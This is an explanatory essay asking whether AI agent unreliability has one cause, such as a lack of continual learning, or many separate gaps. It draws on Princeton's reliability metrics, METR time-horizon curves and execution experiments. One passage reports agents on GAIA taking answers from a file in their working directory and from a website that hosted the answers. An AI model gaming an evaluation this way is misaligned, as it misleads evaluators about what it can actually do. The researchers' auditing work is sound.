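# Will AI reliability failures be fixed by one insight or by many separate improvements?

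## What is the disagreement about?

Today's AI systems can solve graduate-level science problems but still fail at work that a competent clerk would get right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, calls their abilities "jagged" because they score well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some trace most of the failures to one missing capability, usually the ability to learn on the job, and expect a single advance to remove them. Others see many unrelated gaps, each of which needs its own data, training or engineering. The answer affects how soon companies could leave such systems to work unsupervised, and whether developers can reach that point by enlarging the systems they already have.

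An imaginary online shop uses an AI system to handle refunds. The system reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, and pays or refuses. It gets nine requests in ten right, but the operator cannot tell in advance which one will go wrong. One week the system refunds the full price of a discounted order, and the next it refuses a customer whose parcel never arrived. The job is realistic, since OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits such systems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in simulated customer service, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

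### How the refund agent works

The system is built around a language model, a program that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a text. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly its internal units affect one another. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next token across a huge collection of text and adjust the weights when it predicts badly. This gives the model broad knowledge but little practice at doing a job.

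The model gets some of the practice through reinforcement learning. It attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For refunds, developers might build a simulation, called a training environment, of a shop with made-up customers and automatic scoring.

An agent is a model that takes actions. OpenAI lists its components as a model, tools and instructions, which software runs together in a loop. The software sends the model the shop's policy and the customer's message, and the model produces a request, such as looking up an order. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the refund is settled or the agent hands the case to a person.

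All of that has to fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that reasoning gets worse as the text grows, so the useful window is often much smaller than the official one. The agent can adapt to what is in the window, which is called in-context learning. For example, if the instructions say that gift-card orders get store credit, it can follow that rule without having seen it in training. But this doesn't change the model's weights. If a supervisor corrects the agent on Monday and nobody saves the correction, the agent won't have it on Tuesday, whereas a human clerk would probably remember it.

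### Reliability is different from capability

A system has a capability if it can do a task at all. Its reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does a task it can do. The usual test score, an average success rate, does not separate the two.

Suppose two refund agents both succeed 90% of the time. Agent A always fails on orders paid partly by gift card, which make up a tenth of the total, and never fails on anything else. Agent B fails at random on one attempt in ten, whatever the order. If each agent attempts every refund four times, A gets all four attempts right on 90% of refunds, and B on only 66% (0.9⁴). But B gets at least one attempt right on 99.99% of refunds, compared with 90% for A. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* criticizes most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for reporting only the average, which is the same for both agents. The difference matters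 in practice because A's operator can send gift-card orders to a colleague and trust the agent with the rest, while B's operator has to check every refund.

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they take from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result. Robustness is whether performance survives small changes, such as a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability is whether the system's stated confidence tracks its actual success, and safety is how much damage its failures do. Their overall reliability score leaves out safety because an average would hide a rare but very harmful mistake. On their account, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

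### Why small error rates matter in long tasks

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all t steps right with probability p^t. The agent in the example gets each step right 99% of the time, so it completes a ten-step refund about 90% of the time. On a 100-step job, such as reconciling a month of refunds with the bank records, it would succeed about 37% of the time. To succeed about 90% of the time on the longer job, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

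The calculation assumes that every step has to succeed, which is realistic when later steps use the results of earlier ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a minor early error, such as a wrong ID, goes unnoticed and affects every later step. The refund agent might open the wrong customer's order, apply the policy and calculate the amount correctly for that order, and pay the wrong person.

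*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises a more optimistic reading of the same formula. Rearranged, the formula gives the number of steps an agent can manage at a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). At a 50% success rate, an agent with 99% accuracy per step can manage 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can manage 693. The number of steps grows about tenfold even though accuracy per step rises by less than one percentage point.

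In controlled tests on nine models, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell geometrically with the number of steps, as the formula predicts. The fall was steepest in a cipher task where one misapplied edit spoils every later step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found a similar pattern in data from METR, a research organisation that measures agents by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. Ord assumed a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. On that assumption, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each further tenfold cut in the acceptable failure rate shortens the horizon about tenfold.

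Ord no longer thinks the chance of failure is constant. In February 2026, after new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that it falls as a task proceeds. If so, agents would do better on very long tasks than the simple formula implies, and worse on short ones. Estimates for high reliability are uncertain either way, because two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty on how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time.

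Ord's correction has itself met an objection. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length cannot reveal whether risk falls within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all jobs have a 99.9% success rate per step and half have 98%. Overall success is then about 52% at 100 steps and 42% at 200, whereas a constant risk across all jobs would have reduced it to 27%. The risk seems to fall because the hard jobs tend to fail early, even though it stays constant within each job. Repeating the same task several times helps to distinguish a falling risk from differences in difficulty. Zhao did this with METR's data, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. The results from the earlier release suggested a rising risk for five leading models, while those from the later release depended on how METR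 had obtained its human times.

The 37% figure is therefore best taken as a baseline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model but suggests that real outcomes are probably more lopsided, with runs either going fine or going badly wrong.

### The two views

On the single-insight view, most reliability failures share one cause, and one new capability or method would remove them. The usual candidate is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that people are valuable workers because they can learn a job without anyone building a training programme for every small part of it, and that current models can't. Other candidates include weakness in handling outliers, meaning cases too far from the training examples, which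 Marcus blames in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*.

On the long-tail view, reliability failures have many separate causes, most of them individually rare, and developers remove them a few at a time. Many of these causes are procedural gaps, where the model lacks some of the know-how for a particular kind of work. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng describes progress as researchers improving a model in some niche of finance by finding or generating data for that niche, and getting it to use a web browser by building many environments for it to practise in.

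Suppose the agent processes 1,000 refunds and fails on 100 of them. If 90 of those failures have the same cause, one repair raises the success rate from 90% to 99%, but if each has its own cause, the same gain takes 90 repairs. Someone also has to find each cause before repairing it, which is slow when a cause turns up only once in 10,000 refunds. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* concludes from this kind of reasoning that fixing problems as they appear will never bring the failure rate close to zero. Ng is more hopeful and expects piecemeal work to keep driving rapid progress. Both positions are compatible with the long-tail view.

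### Causes, remedies and scaling

People arguing about AI reliability often treat three questions as one: how many causes the failures have, how many remedies they need, and whether those remedies are new ideas or more scaling. Scaling means improving a system by using more computation, more data or a larger model while keeping the method broadly the same.

In the simplest case, the refund agent fails because it retains nothing from its work, and a new learning method fixes that. But one cause can also lead to an endless list of patches, so a long list of patches is poor evidence that there are many causes. For example, the agent might treat every request as the most familiar kind of refund. The operator would then write a rule for gift cards, another for bundles, and another for bundles bought with gift cards. This is close to standard practice, since OpenAI advises builders to write edge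 cases into the instructions and add safeguards as they find new weaknesses. Deep Learning with Python's *Future of AI* calls the upkeep of language models a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers patch failing prompts one by one without fixing the general problem, and patched prompts fail again when the wording changes slightly.

The causes may be separate. The agent might lack the gift-card rule, make mistakes in currency conversion, pay twice when the payment tool times out, and misread sarcasm. These problems have little in common, and on the long-tail view each needs its own fix.

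Even so, one capability might fix all of them. In a reply beneath Patel's essay, a reader imagines a large collective of AI agents that studies its own failures, talks to customers, builds training environments for whatever skill is missing, and trains on them. The refund agent's four faults would still be unrelated, but no human would have to fix them. This case fits half of each definition, because it has many causes but a single remedy. A defender of the single-insight view could say that the real cause was the inability to learn missing skills, and it is hard to see what observation would settle that. It is more useful to argue about how many remedies people have to supply than about how many causes there are, because the number of remedies determines how much work is left.

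More scaling might also help. A larger model trained on more data might shrink all four faults at once, without a new idea and without anyone having identified them. Pre-training on the public web did something like this for general knowledge. Marcus denies that scaling will work for outliers, which he says have troubled neural networks since the 1990s, and wants to combine neural networks with rule-based systems. More than one new idea may be needed. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six research problems and counts continual learning and reliability as two of them. Training environments are hard to classify. Adding more of them leaves the method unchanged and so counts as scaling, but if developers must build one for every skill, the work looks a lot like patching.

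### What each view predicts

If the single-insight view is right, one advance should suddenly improve performance on unrelated tasks. The refund agent and a system that examines microscope slides would get better at about the same time, even though nobody had trained either on its particular failures. On the long-tail view, improvement should be uneven and follow the developers' effort. For example, fixing the refund agent's mistakes with gift cards would not improve its currency conversion.

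Breadth is a better test here than suddenness. Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually. He thinks a laboratory will release a partial version, competitors will copy it, and reaching the human level may take another five to ten years. Such an advance would show no jump on a chart, but it should still help with tasks that nobody had targeted. Scaling can also produce broad gains, so a broad gain favours the single-insight view only if computation and training data stayed roughly the same. The self-repairing collective is harder to recognise from outside because its gains would come task by task, like those from developers' separate improvements. An observer would have to find out whether the agents or their developers had made the repairs.

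## What do measurements of failure reveal about its causes?

Researchers can seldom observe directly why an agent failed, but they can rule out some explanations by measuring the pattern of its failures, such as whether the same task fails every time or whether one mistake makes the next more likely. For example, a refund agent that always fails on gift cards probably lacks a rule for them. If an agent gets the same refund right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, it can do the task, so the failure has some other cause.

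### How the Princeton team tested 15 models

The most detailed measurements of this kind come from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, running code and handling files. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. An audit by other researchers found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

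The team ran each task five times under identical conditions. Where the provider allowed it, they set the temperature to zero, which stops the model from picking its next token at random. Even then, hardware rounding and the load on the provider's servers cause small differences between runs. The team also disturbed the tasks by rewording each instruction in five ways, making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changing date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the records for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid.

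The results yield twelve scores between 0 and 1. Four cover consistency: whether the agent reaches the same outcome each time, takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. Three cover robustness to tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions. Three cover predictability. Calibration measures whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, for example whether it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it is 80% confident. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. The last two cover safety: how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm the violations do.

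### The outcome-consistency formula

Outcome consistency is the measurement most directly relevant to the causes of failure. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, the score for that task is (2p − 1)², and the overall score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

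An agent that succeeds in half its runs (p = 0.5) scores 0. At p = 0.8 it scores 0.36, so a single failure in five runs lowers the score by almost two thirds. It scores 1 at p = 1 and also at p = 0, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. The two refund agents from the previous section both succeed 90% of the time. Agent A, which always fails on gift cards and never on anything else, scores 1, while Agent B, which fails at random on one attempt in ten, scores 0.64.

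The study's preprint made an error in this calculation, as Princeton's *Methodology* page explains. It estimated the variance with a correction meant for inferring an unknown population from a small sample. With five runs, the correction inflated the variance by a quarter, which pushed the score of every task with mixed results below zero, and the software then set those scores to zero. An agent that succeeded four times in five therefore scored no better than one that succeeded three times in five. The final version corrects the error. The preprint's outcome-consistency figures are too low, but the team found that its general conclusion still held.

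### What improved and what did not

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a lot but reliability rose only a little. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, while consistency barely improved. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives scores for all 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93, and discrimination from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent scores 0.54 on discrimination, so its confidence is almost useless for identifying which answers need checking. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest consistency, 0.80, because it fails most tasks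 every time.

The gap between the two benchmarks is also large. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scores 79.5% for accuracy and 0.84 for overall consistency. On GAIA, it scores 62.8% and 0.61, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent has fewer ways to go wrong at a customer service desk with a fixed set of tools than on the open web, but they don't rule out other explanations, such as differences in difficulty.

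Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The team attributes this to larger models having more ways of solving a problem, which makes them vary more from run to run. The records give this some support, since agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order. If that is right, scaling would add to one source of unreliability while reducing others. But some of the smaller models' consistency probably comes from failing the same tasks every time. The team makes this point about the hardest GAIA tasks, where some models became more consistent as their accuracy fell.

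The robustness results are more informative about causes. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but several lost accuracy when the team reworded the instructions, particularly on GAIA. Suppose an agent books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM". It can already book flights, so a procedural gap is a poor explanation for the failure, and a dataset of more booking tasks might not fix it.

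### Systematic and random failures

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure by dividing a model's error into bias, the tendency to settle on a particular wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to give different answers on different attempts. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of total error (bias² + variance) that comes from variance.

On a pass-or-fail task with success rate p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the sum of a bias part, (1 − p)², and a variance part, p(1 − p). Of the two refund agents, Agent A always fails on some refunds and always succeeds on the rest, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. Agent B has p = 0.9 on every refund, which gives 0.01 for bias and 0.09 for variance. Its error-incoherence is therefore 90%, even though it makes as many mistakes as A.

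The paper is mainly about what dangerous failures would look like. A failing AI consistently pursues the wrong objective when bias dominates, while its failures look more like industrial accidents when variance dominates. The paper takes its name from a 2023 proposal by Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. In a synthetic environment the researchers built, variance came to dominate the error as models grew larger. This shows that the trend is possible, but not that agents doing ordinary work follow it.

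As a rough check on ordinary work, the table compares three models on τ-bench. The figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the corresponding pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
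| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Share of runs with no broken rule | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Tasks with mixed results (of 26) | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks failed every time (of 26) | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

The last two rows are calculated from the dashboard's accuracy and consistency figures, assuming that each model attempted each task three times. The paper reports five runs per task, but the published numbers fit only three. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three per task), but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five per task) rounds to 79.5%.

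On this reading, the number of tasks that the model fails every time falls from at least 16 to two or three, while the number with mixed results falls only from seven to five. Most of the systematic failures on this benchmark are gone in the newer models, but most of the random ones remain. After the usual adjustment for a small number of runs, variance accounts for about 11% of Claude 3 Haiku's error, 19% of GPT-5.2's and 31% of GPT-5.5's.

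These numbers are small enough that a single task could change them noticeably. Part of the trend is also automatic, because a model that can't do a task at all fails it consistently. Three runs miss some random failures, since an agent with a 10% chance of failing a task will pass all three attempts 73% of the time. Pass-or-fail scoring also counts an agent as systematic if it fails a task in a different way each time, which *The Hot Mess of AI* would count as variance.

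Even so, the pattern doesn't fit a simple version of either view well. If failures were mostly procedural gaps, repairing the gaps should leave an agent that either can or can't do each task, and the mixed results would need a separate explanation. On the single-insight view, the shared cause could be whatever makes models unreliable at tasks they can already do. But it isn't obvious that continual learning would fix this. Learning a skill doesn't help an agent that already has it but applies it only four times in five. Continual learning would also have to make existing skills more reliable, as practice does for people.

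Some consistent failures come from outside the model. While checking the GAIA tests, the Princeton team found that agents had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because the surrounding software lacked one component. The team also found that agents could get the correct answers from a file left in their working directory, and that in many cases they went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The team closed both routes. On τ-bench, removing the 24 faulty tasks improved predictability and safety for almost every model, since an agent that solves a task correctly and confidently looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys don't explain the random failures.

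### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

Two models with the same accuracy can fail as differently as Agents A and B, so reliability is worth measuring separately. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, since a model that is always right is automatically consistent and can express complete confidence in everything. But they consider it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones.

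The reply is a good defence of measuring reliability separately, but it is weaker as a forecast. For an average accuracy a, outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², which is the score of an agent with the same success rate on every task. That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. If scaling pushes accuracy on a fixed set of tasks close to 100%, consistency on those tasks must approach 1. This limit doesn't cover reworded instructions or tasks outside the set, which are both common in real work.

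The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. The team tested agents on only two benchmarks, a narrow sample of what agents do, and used only one set of surrounding software for each. The safety scores depend on another language model's judgment. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Providers don't let users set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so their results are not fully comparable with those of other models.

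### Does failure on long tasks have a constant rate?

Task length gives a different kind of evidence. METR's original test suite contained 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR recorded how long people needed for each task, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each agent's success rate by task length. An agent's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which its curve predicts those success rates.

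Ord assumed in 2025 that an agent's risk of failure per minute is constant. If so, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is fixed. If the risk is λ and one failure ruins the task, the agent's chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt), the formula for radioactive decay. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon for that rate, −ln(s)/λ. The 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon is therefore ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32. The failure rate cancels out, so the ratio should be the same for a weak agent and a strong one.

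The 50% horizon in this model is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord regarded the ratio of 0.25 as close enough to the 0.32 that a constant failure rate predicts, given how noisy the results were. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in late 2025, is much further off. On the original suite, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

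People don't fit the model either. They succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, so with a constant failure rate they would succeed at about 6% of 12-hour tasks. They actually succeeded at more than 20%.

Hamilton's analysis, which changed Ord's mind, adds a parameter, k, that allows the risk of failure to change during a task. The chance of success becomes e^(−(λt)^k), and the ratio of the two horizons becomes 0.32^(1/k). The risk is constant when k is 1 and falls over time when k is lower. Hamilton's estimates of k, as Ord reports them, are about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which correspond to ratios of about 0.15 and 0.05. Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected its k to be close to the human value, because it did so well at 50% and only averagely at 80%. Hamilton's estimate was instead close to the values for other agents.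 Ord found this puzzling and thought it might be due to noise.

There are other reasons for some caution about the ratio. The 80% figure depends partly on the shape of the curve METR chose to fit. METR also listed ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer could score every task, none involved dealing with other agents, and resource limits were loose.

### What unequal tasks do to the ratio

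The low ratio can also arise when tasks of the same length are unequally hard, as Zhao's objection in the previous section suggests, even if the risk does not fall within any single task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half 10 hours. The overall success rate on tasks of t hours is then the average of 2^(−t) and 2^(−t/10). It reaches 80% at about 38 minutes and 50% at about 2 hours and 36 minutes. The ratio is about 0.25, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although the failure rate within each group is constant.

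The ratio falls because the two horizons depend on different tasks. The hard tasks fail early and pull the average below 80%. By the time the average reaches 50%, most of the hard tasks have failed, and the remaining successes come mainly from the easy tasks, which fail much later.

With two groups of equal size, the half-lives would have to differ about a thousandfold, rather than tenfold, to produce Opus 4.5's ratio of about 0.09. That may be more plausible than it sounds, since an agent can be almost flawless at one kind of programming and hopeless at another. Alternatively, the risk of failure may fall as tasks proceed, or the estimate for this model may be off. In each case, a single failure rate for every task describes the data poorly.

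This is evidence against a uniform rate, but a single cause could still explain it. Suppose the refund agent's only fault is that it never learns how the shop works. This hardly matters on routine refunds, where the agent's half-life is 10 hours, but on unusual ones, where a human clerk would rely on experience, its half-life is 1 hour. That one cause produces a ratio of 0.25 because its strength varies from task to task.

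Many separate faults can also produce a constant failure rate. Suppose the agent has 100 unrelated faults, each of which would give it a half-life of 100 hours if it were the only one. Independent failure rates add up, so the agent's overall half-life is 1 hour. Its success curve is the same as that of an agent with one large fault, and both have a ratio of 0.32. Either the long-tail view or the single-insight view could therefore be right about an agent, whether its failure rate is constant or varies widely. The shape of the curve measures how much the agent's failure rate varies from task to task, not how many faults it has.

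Comparing the curves of different models helps only slightly more. According to Ord, k has stayed close to 0.6 as models improved, while λ has shrunk. This means newer agents fail in much the same pattern as older ones but at a lower rate across all task lengths. Broad gains from scaling could explain this, but so could steady repair of many small faults, provided developers found them in short and long tasks alike.

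### Isolating errors of execution

Experiments can reveal more about causes than curves can, because a researcher can change one thing and keep the rest the same. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* does this with a simple task that requires neither knowledge nor planning. The researchers gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary stayed in the context window throughout, and the researchers supplied the words in order, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

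They first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (weights), and told them to answer without intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. An average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that decline. Larger models stayed correct for considerably more turns than smaller ones, even though the first turn was easy for nearly all of them.

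Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The growing text might have been distracting the model, or the model might have been reacting to its own earlier mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

Both effects occurred. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes. By contrast, a person doing the same sums would normally improve with practice.

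Scaling fixed only one of the two effects. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were close to perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve this problem, but removing earlier turns from the context window reduced it.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. In versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every previous answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which weakens the model's tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh. The experiment doesn't show which matters more.

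Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Even very large models could not do more than six at 80% accuracy without reasoning, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120 with it, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176. These models are from 2025, and the size of the increase matters more here than the absolute numbers.

The paper uses these results to answer Shojaee and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models eventually fail as a puzzle gets longer and took this as evidence that their reasoning is an illusion. The paper argues that the models in that study followed the correct plan for many steps before they slipped, so they failed in carrying out the plan rather than in choosing it. The paper's own task is only adding up numbers, and the researchers describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They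 also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including GAIA and a simulated web shop.

Self-conditioning cannot explain every failure, however. It begins only after the first mistake, and the researchers counted a run as failed at its first error, so it cannot have brought Qwen3-32B below 50% within 15 turns. Self-conditioning matters in work where an agent could notice a mistake and correct it. If the refund agent opens the wrong order and realises this two steps later, it can still save the task, but a model that imitates its own errors is less likely to recover. Ord also inferred poor recovery from METR's curves, and it may be one reason why people do better than models on long tasks.

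The experiment partly supports both views. Even a task this simple had several separate sources of error, and a larger model helped with some but not with self-conditioning, which is what we would expect if the long-tail view were right. But a single change in training method fixed more than one kind of failure. It removed self-conditioning and also let models carry out far longer sequences, though it seems unlikely that anyone had trained them to add up the values of five-letter words.

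Reasoning did not make agents reliable in general. In the Princeton tests, reasoning models were on average more reliable than other models, but their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy. On τ-bench, they were not significantly more consistent from one run to the next.

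## Why might one missing capability explain most failures?

Measurements leave the causes of failure open, so researchers who blame a single missing capability usually argue from a comparison with people. A new clerk at the refund desk makes plenty of mistakes in the first week and few by the third month. The refund agent is no better in the third month than on the first day unless someone changes it. The full argument has four steps:

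1. People become reliable at almost any job by practising it.
2. Current AI systems do not.
3. They fall short in this way on unrelated tasks, from refunds to video editing.
4. A shortfall that turns up everywhere probably has one cause.

### Where does human reliability come from?

In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* of November 2025, Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, concludes that people probably have a better way of learning than AI models, and not just better inborn knowledge. He accepts that evolution may explain human reliability in seeing and moving, in which case those skills would reveal little about learning. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with excellent vision, and Sutskever thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution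 to have prepared anyone for them, yet people still learn them quickly and robustly.

The comparison may still be unfair to machines, because people built jobs and tools around human error. Factories took a long time to become safe, and work that nobody could do safely either changed or disappeared. A refund desk has confirmation screens, spending limits and a manager who approves large payments because clerks make mistakes. Agents make different mistakes, and nobody has spent a century designing workplaces around those. Existing jobs therefore consist largely of things people can do reliably, and any other kind of worker would seem unreliable at them.

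Defenders of the argument reply that people seem able to become reliable at almost anything, while AI systems are not more reliable than people at any serious task. The claim about AI is doubtful, since few people could add as many numbers in their heads as GPT-5 did in the running-total experiment.

Practice also takes a long time, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency. Even trained people make serious mistakes. For example, accountants at a prestigious firm once left city tax off Mowshowitz's return. He accepts an estimate from Claude Opus that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, and that slightly less than half of this learning happens on the job. This estimate is only a guess, but the clerk with three months' experience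 also had ten or more years of school.

These objections help explain why a trained clerk makes few mistakes, but not why the clerk makes fewer with time. The clerk has the same screens, limits and manager in the third month as in the first week, so most of the improvement must come from the clerk. The comparison with people is sound as long as it is about improvement rather than initial reliability.

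### Can models improve with practice?

In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), which he hosts, Patel made the best-known case that language models can't improve with practice as people do. He had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to help produce the show. He wanted models to make automatic transcripts readable, choose clips to post online, and write essays with him passage by passage. These short language tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. It bothered him more that the results didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

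Patel compares improving a model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns to play this way, however good the instructions become, but writing better instructions is all a user can do for a model.

Models do adapt within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its suggestions for the next paragraph could be good. The model lost all of that when the session ended. The programming tool Claude Code summarises long sessions to preserve such lessons, but it would often undo an optimisation he had worked out with it because the summary had left out the reason.

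Mowshowitz thinks Patel gave up too early. Patel could start each session with a set of his own edits as examples, and write the reason for an optimisation into the code, where the model would see it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied below the essay that he thinks some fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) and a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that companies just haven't made this easy.

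Models can improve with practice, but the products available in mid-2025 needed someone else to do the work of improving them, whereas Patel's editors did that work themselves.

### Is the shortfall the same on unrelated tasks?

Patel's examples all involve editing to one person's taste, which an assistant can hardly learn except from that person. Greenblatt agrees that learning may be the obstacle there, but thinks something else limits AI on most useful tasks. He noted that software engineering agents at the time couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because they were bad at acting as agents or were generally confused. Nobody learns much about a job in three hours, so a lack of learning on the job can't explain most of that gap, although the person does bring years of earlier practice.

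METR's later results partly support Greenblatt. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. Agents became able to do much longer tasks without learning on the job, but their reliability improved far less. Ordinary progress may therefore have failed to supply something that reliability needs.

Sutskever's main example is a different kind of failure from Patel's. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first, and the two can keep alternating. The exchange is normally still in the context window, so forgetting between sessions doesn't explain the failure.

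Sutskever offers two explanations for why models look better on tests than they are at work. Reinforcement learning may make them too narrowly focused, or companies may build training environments inspired by the tests they want to do well on. The second explanation also requires models to generalise poorly, because otherwise practice on test-like problems would improve their other work too.

### Does a shared shortfall have a shared cause?

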